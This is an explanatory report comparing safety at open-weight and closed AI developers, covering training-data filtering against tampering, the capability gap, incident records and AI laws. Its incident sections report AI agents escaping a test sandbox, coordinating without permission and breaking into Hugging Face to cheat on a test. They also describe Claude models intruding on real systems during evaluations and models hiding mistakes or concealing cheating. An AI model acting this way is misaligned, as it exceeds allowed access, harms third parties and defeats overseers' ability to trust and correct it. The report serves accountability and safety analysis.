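The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, but the models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models also still lacked the missing knowledge after the team trained them on unrelated, harmless text. The same training quickly disabled a safeguard added after the main training, so a business adapting a model to its own documents could disable such a safeguard by accident.

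Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, finding the answer in an accompanying passage about as well as the unfiltered model. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But none of the models held up when they were both trained further and given the information. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from a model that repeats it.

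They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone, and sometimes the models scored higher on the knowledge tests.

The study shows that an open model can have a safeguard that survives a fair amount of tampering. It is less certain how well this would work on frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times the size of the models in the study, and larger models may learn the same facts from fewer documents. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about biology, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The longest retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined could do much more retraining than that.

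Computer security is harder to filter because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related material from the training data while keeping general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express. The filtered model still did better than the one it replaced, so filtering slowed the growth of this ability but did not stop it.

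### What open developers report doing

OpenAI's study and Moonshot's filtering are unusual. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one per developer, and looked for five kinds of safety work.

| Safety work | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| **Choosing or filtering training data for safety** | 6 |
| **Testing what the model can do after harmful alteration** | 1 (gpt-oss) |
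| **Training the model to resist alteration** | 0 |
| **Releasing the model in stages** | 0 |
| **Making copies traceable** | 0 |

Six reports mention training data. Two of them cover it in only one to three sentences, and some of the others describe later rounds of training, where a filter may protect less against tampering. The reports for DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mention none of the five.

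Casper and colleagues stress that a missing mention doesn't mean the developer skipped the work. The table also leaves out separate filters that some developers published for others to install alongside their models. But a developer that had tested an altered copy of its model and found it harmless would have good reason to publish the result, so the lack of such tests in nine reports probably reflects a real gap in testing.

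Nearly all ten developers are companies, so these figures are weak evidence about non-profits. The Swiss consortium tests a copy of each model with its refusals removed, and EleutherAI helped build the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the companies did not report work like this, but two projects are too few to represent the whole open research community.

Safety practice in 2026 looks mixed. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, but its previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. Refusals would not have stopped a skilled attacker for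 long, but they can discourage people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

### Amodei and Krikorian on withdrawal

During the July 2026 dispute over open weights, Dario Amodei and Raffi Krikorian disagreed about how much it matters that a developer can withdraw a model.

Amodei argued in his statement for Anthropic that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and can never withdraw them. This lack of control matters most if defence is slower than attack, as he feared it would be in biology. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid vaccines, as a defence that was slow even in the best case.

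He proposed mandatory tests to determine whether each open model is too dangerous, rather than concluding that they all are. He also pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open weights safer. He accepted that the testing would work only if China took part.

Krikorian replied that a lab withdraws access by enforcing its contract with its customers, and "the people in Amodei's threat model were never customers". They can choose from about two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop. The companies that publish the most capable ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are mostly beyond the reach of American law. He also thought people were debating the wrong thing, because the same open model can power a fraudulent call centre or a nurses' advice line, depending on the software built around it.

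*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, defends openness but concedes to Amodei that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower some risks by keeping their weights private and filtering requests. It argues that many others can also prevent harm, including banks that block payments, security firms that fix software, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. In August 2025, its author saw little evidence that open models were materially increasing the risk of catastrophe, and thought governments should have stronger evidence before restricting them.

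Krikorian is right that an American lab cannot protect the world by withdrawing a model if attackers can download an equally capable one. His argument is in effect about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing open models. It works for a model that only matches them, but it doesn't justify publishing the first open model with a new and dangerous ability. So its strength depends on how far open models are behind closed ones.

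### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent estimate. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

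The gap changes constantly. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from AISI, and from Mozilla, whose September figure appears in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | What it measures | Gap |
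|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

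The gap seems to be wider for hacking than for general ability, though AISI found that it had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. All these estimates compare released models, so open models are further behind the models labs use internally.

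The most capable open models are also hard to run, so Krikorian's point about laptops applies to smaller ones. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading open model in Mozilla's comparison. These hardware requirements give some protection against people with little money, but not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

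By these estimates, Krikorian is mostly right about abilities that closed models have had for more than about half a year, and Amodei's concern applies mainly to newer ones. In June, Uren (2026) went further than Krikorian. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability. AISI's tests suggest this was premature. The best open model for hacking that month, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured.

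A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Even then, repairs sometimes reach users too late. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

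In biology, a delay of a few months helps much less, because Amodei himself says a defence takes years. If a closed lab develops a model that could help with a biological weapon, and an open developer matches it six months later, the lab's ability to withdraw its model will only have delayed the danger. Amodei's example therefore supports filtering and testing by every capable developer more strongly than it supports closed models. In a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. They also want governments to prepare for misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because prevention will sometimes fail.

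### Where closed models are weak

A closed lab's safeguards can fail while the lab still controls the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believed were Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers broke into a few of these, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025). SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning the targets.

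This case counts against Krikorian's claim that dangerous people were never the labs' customers. These hackers used Anthropic's service, so the company could detect them and cut them off. But it did so only after some of the attacks had succeeded, and nothing prevented the hackers from continuing with an open model.

Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Amodei thinks large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. The original lab's filters and monitoring don't cover the copy, and the copy's developer may publish the weights. The protection a closed lab offers therefore depends partly on whether it can stop people from collecting its model's answers in bulk.

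Theft of the weights would be worse. A thief could run the model without filters and train away its refusals, as anyone who downloads an open model can, and the lab could not recall the copy. Unlike after an open release, honest researchers and defenders would not have the weights, and they might not even know about the theft. Companies scored poorly on their White House promise to guard against such theft, though no confirmed case was public at the end of 2025.

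If someone stole the weights of a closed lab's model, only safeguards built into those weights would still offer any protection, and a lack of dangerous knowledge would probably last longer than trained refusals. A closed lab therefore also has reason to filter dangerous material from its training data and to test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, what its model could do if someone tried to make it dangerous.

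## Compare the record of accidents and misuse

Both kinds of developer have had safeguards fail, and how they act before and after a failure is evidence of how careful they are. For any incident, a reader can ask what harm followed, whether commercial pressure contributed, who found the problem, how soon the people affected and the public heard about it, and what the developer changed.

How an incident happened and who discovered it can help identify the developer's weakness. If a company ignored a warning to meet a launch date, the problem was its intentions, whereas failing to notice the warning shows a lack of competence. The developer's monitoring was probably poor if the victim discovered the problem first, but if a journalist revealed it, the developer may have known and kept quiet.

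The incidents that labs publish about their own agents are mostly accidents, in which a model does harm that nobody intended. Most recorded harm from open models is misuse by strangers, who use the models to do harm on purpose.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented incident involved both kinds of developer. In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a research model it never planned to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 700 AI agents running on these models escaped from the test environment, coordinated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test. The count of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra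 and Greenblatt, 2026).

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published in August, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **26 May** | Agents in training get past the limits on internet access. Around this time, an internal team notices some forbidden access | |
| **27 June** | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. They let it continue | |
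| **5 July** | A second alert reveals a break-in on an internal service. Staff take the service offline and begin repairs | |
| **7 July** | Hacking tests resume | |
| **8–9 July** | Agents reach the internet through another flaw | |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| **16 July** | | Announces the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
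| **17 July** | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data | |
| **19 July** | A new alert leads staff to investigate their own models | |
| **20 July** | Connects its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Confirms that details of the two investigations match |
| **21 July** | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it three days after cutting off access. OpenAI took another four days to realise that its own models were responsible.

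OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, later told a conference that staff did not realise their models had broken out again until Hugging Face's announcement.

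The direct harm seems to have been limited, but someone who wanted to do damage could have done a great deal with the access the agents gained. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models on its site. However, OpenAI reports that they ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and gained administrator powers over part of its network.

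No published account shows that a launch date or a sales target caused the accident, and the model that caused most of the damage was not for sale. But OpenAI let the test continue after the first alert and resumed testing two days after the second. It later said stricter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that its earlier controls favoured speed. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry, called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

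A non-profit could make the same mistakes with the same models, although few could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did.

Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI stopped the hacking test, locked away the research model and rebuilt the affected systems. On 25 July it stopped all training of that model and others derived from it, and in August it announced a wider pause.

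### Why Hugging Face turned to an open model

Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Its staff first tried leading closed models through their developers' paid services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' filters, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, by Forlini (2026), identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

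The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. They reconstructed the attack in hours, which they said would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, they did not have to send the stolen passwords in the log to another company.

Some accounts exaggerate what GLM-5.2 did. Aaj News ran the headline *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, but Hugging Face says it used the model to analyse the log. Hugging Face credits its own monitoring system, which also uses language models, with detecting the attack.

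The people involved drew different lessons from this. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Its advice to defenders is well supported. A closed lab could exempt approved defenders from its filters, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Even with an exemption, the company would have to send sensitive data to the lab.

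Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's statement that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and that people would solve it in the open. Secrecy did contribute to the problem in one way, because Hugging Face spent a week investigating an attacker that OpenAI could have identified from its own records. But publishing a model's weights doesn't secure the environment where its developer tests it, and if the research model had been public, OpenAI could not have restricted access to it.

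David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His argument omits that the same limits also hinder attackers. About two weeks before the intrusion, security researchers had warned that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The refusals at Hugging Face are a good reason to improve how labs recognise defenders, but a weaker reason to remove the filters for everyone.

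In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open models would have prevented an American company from defending itself. A ban would have taken away the model Hugging Face chose, but the company could still have defended itself if another open model could do the same analysis well enough. Nobody has reported testing whether one could.

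Better procedures might have prevented the attack without any advance in safety research. OpenAI's staff had two alerts before the intrusion, and the company concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. OpenAI concluded that safety and security must keep pace with what models can do. This is reasonable, since its agents used flaws that nobody knew about, but it overstates the role of fast technical progress in the accident.

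Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the models had come from a Chinese company. His comparison is a useful check on bias, because people should judge the same accident by the same standard at OpenAI and DeepSeek, whether they treat it as proof of recklessness or excuse it.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

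| Subject | Terms | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July or later | The investigators could not examine the events of May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| **Questions** | Seven, on what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the test itself contributed | They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs |
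| **Evidence** | About 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning, and interviews with staff | They could not run the main model to see how it would behave in other situations |
| **Publication** | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work | They had to negotiate how to describe what OpenAI removed |

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. As in METR's earlier review of four companies, the need for good relations with AI developers affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators also worried that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they say they stand by their conclusions.

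The records were also too long to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) is about this reliance.

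US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to Sam Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the records. He also complained that OpenAI had not told Congress how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, agreed that the scope was too narrow. He told the New York Times, in an article The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the break-in to OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would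 use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

The investigators seem to have been honest and willing to embarrass OpenAI. They revealed a much larger operation than the company had first described, and Hugging Face's separate records confirm the attack and roughly how it happened. The limits on the investigation's scope matter more than the redactions because they exclude the questions on which OpenAI had most to lose. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's account of why staff missed the warnings and whether the repairs will work. Before publishing these findings, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. However, the agreed questions left out how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

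### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and within a day Anthropic had found six tests in which the models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest was from April. In the worst case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data and continued even after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

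According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had instructions saying they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor, had left the connection open. Meta reported a similar accident involving the same contractor, so one firm's mistake affected two competing labs.

Anthropic told the organisations and the contractor on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It deserves credit for searching and for publishing results that nobody else was likely to uncover, since neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion. But Anthropic began searching about three months after the first break-in, and only because a competitor had announced a break-in. It acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had watched the tests as they ran.

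Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which suggests that such accidents were rare in Anthropic's tests. This rate does not apply to Claude in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off filters for the tests that customers' models have, and most customers do not ask the models to break into anything.

OpenAI's record on disclosure is worse. In September, outside researchers published evidence that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers since mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had kept quiet because the behaviour resembled what it had already disclosed. The harm was minor, but OpenAI chose to withhold this information, whereas the missed alerts in June and July may have been honest mistakes. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least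 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers soon traced the agents to those additional sites.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more incident reports and promised to keep publishing them under a new disclosure framework (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The cases included models that hid mistakes from users and one that wrote unauthorised instructions telling an agent to conceal cheating. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that the oldest case was almost a year old, and that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people made them public.

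By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them.

According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of about three months is serious even when little harm follows, because a government cannot check for stolen data or warn patients about a breach it does not know about.

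OpenAI's new framework should make its later record easier to judge, but the company still decides what to include. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that American transparency laws did not cover these events.

### Harm from products on sale

Commercial pressure is easier to see in a product than in a research test. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

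OpenAI explained the decision a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The company trusted the user data over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had made the flattery worse.

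This account is good evidence because OpenAI had reason not to publish it. It doesn't mention revenue, but a company that judges a model by whether users like it is measuring something close to sales. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

Plaintiffs have made more serious claims about the same product in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to launch before a rival Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four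 of them over suicides.

The allegations in the complaints and OpenAI's defence are not court findings. This death came two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have caused it. If the parents proved the claim about shortened testing, it would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure than anything OpenAI has admitted about the update.

Control over a closed model helps only if the company uses it. In July 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours.

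Around the new year, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images. X had previously sued the group, so neither side was neutral. Even a tenth of the estimated total would be a major failure. The company first restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers, which limited the harm but also gave people a reason to subscribe. It blocked edits that undress real people only after governments had begun to intervene.

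### Documented misuse of open models

The most reliable counts for open models also concern abusive images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images offline, where nobody could detect them.

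*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models fine-tuned to imitate particular individuals, 96% of whom were women. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since late 2022. A download does not prove that anyone made an abusive image, but someone can make thousands with a single model.

These tools mostly build on image models published by companies, so they are weak evidence about universities and non-profits. EleutherAI's GPT-J is a clearer example. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that criminals were selling WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails, which apparently ran on GPT-J. EleutherAI had no shareholders pressing for a release, but criminals could still use its model once it was public. Two years later, Cato Networks found newer versions of WormGPT that used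 Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and xAI's closed Grok, so criminals were willing to use both open and closed models.

There is less evidence about cyberattacks. A consultant at GuidePoint Security said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. These discussions show interest but don't establish that anyone carried out an attack. What the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. It ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

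Some reports of harm from "open AI" do not involve an open model. In May 2026 someone uploaded malicious software to Hugging Face under the name of a fake OpenAI project. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) gives an estimate of 244,000 downloads, though the figure is uncertain. The attacker needed only a famous name and a popular site, so the incident is evidence about how Hugging Face checks uploads.

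Closed labs can describe misuse of their models in much more detail than developers of open models can. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Russian-speaking groups had tried to improve malware with ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, which it could count because they used accounts on its service. Z.ai could not make a similar list for people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

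### Why raw counts mislead

This difference in visibility can reverse a comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people know of 20 incidents with closed models and 5 with open ones, and that half of closed-model incidents become known but only one in 20 open-model incidents does. The actual totals would then be 40 incidents with closed models and 100 with open ones.

| | Closed models | Open models |
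|---|---|---|
| **Incidents that people know of** | 20 | 5 |
| **Share of incidents that become known** | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| **All incidents** | 20 × 2 = 40 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

In this example, the known cases make closed models look four times as harmful, but open models had two and a half times as many incidents in total. That result depends on what share of each group's incidents becomes known, which nobody has measured. If one in eight open-model incidents became known, both groups would have had 40 incidents. If one in four did, open models would have had only 20.

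The comparison should also account for how much each kind of model is used. If people gave closed models 800 million tasks and open models 200 million, 40 incidents with closed models would be 0.05 per million tasks, and 100 with open models would be 0.5, ten times the rate. Incidents also vary too much in severity to count equally. A simple count would give an unwanted wiki edit the same weight as a breach of medical data.

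Real cases suggest that many incidents with closed models stay hidden as well. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know until Anthropic told them. METR warns that its list in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, drawn mostly from public reports, could be missing much more severe cases that companies missed or did not report.

Investigators may also be unable to tell whether a closed or an open model was responsible. When Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, it did not know which kind the attacker had used. It found out because OpenAI had records of its own agents' work and came forward. If a criminal had run a downloaded model instead, no developer would have had such records, and the case might not have been attributed to either kind.

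Incident counts can also make a developer look worse for finding and reporting its own problems. Anthropic's total for these tests rose from zero to three incidents because it reviewed 141,006 test runs, while a lab that never looked would still report none. Readers should therefore find out how thoroughly a developer searched, and whether it had promised to publish what it found, before treating a short list as a sign of safety.

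## See what laws and auditors can check

A developer's list of incidents is more informative when a law defines what belongs on it and penalises omissions. California and the European Union already have such laws for the most capable models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and most duties in a similar Illinois law begin a year later.

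The state details come mainly from the California Legislature's *SB 53*, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) and National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model.

| | California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | European Union: AI Act |
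|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
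| **Annual outside audit** | No | No | Yes | No, but the Code asks for outside evaluators in most cases |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

According to Mondaq, the state laws apply to any developer, even a foreign one, whose models people in the state can use. They make no general exception for open weights. A non-profit that trained a model in California using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a basic report on it and report serious incidents, but most non-profits would be exempt from the heavier duties because of the revenue test.

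### California enforces the company's own rules

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

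Safety frameworks used to be voluntary, but a company that ignores its own framework can now be breaking the law. The company still writes the framework, though, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and published the change with an explanation, as the law requires.

The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and a European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

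In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies verify the companies' reports. They think the state still needs better evaluators and more complete information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the paper have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

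Illinois adds a yearly audit requirement from 2028. Large developers must hire an independent expert, publish a redacted version of the expert's report and send it to the state. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

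TechNet's objection is strongest where an auditor has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Illinois audit mainly covers whether a company complies with the law and has working internal controls. Both are easier to judge, but a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

### Where Europe's exemption for open models ends

The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with the architecture and instructions for use, is exempt from only the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply if the licence restricts who may use the model, as Llama's does.

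The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

Most non-profit models fall well short of that. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Ai2's larger Olmo 3 model has about 32 billion weights and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, operations. That is 12% of the European threshold and about 1% of the American one. Ai2 therefore avoids the heaviest duties mainly because its model is small.

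The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A developer can train a small model on specialised biological data, or use distillation to improve an existing model with little computing. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

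The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The safety and security chapter sets the reporting deadlines in the table, which depend on the harm. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and ten to report a death.

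### Incidents the law misses, and staff who report them

California's definition of a critical safety incident would exclude many of the accidents that labs disclosed in 2026. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion into Hugging Face began in a hacking test and injured nobody, which helps explain Tyler Johnston's point that American transparency laws did not cover it.

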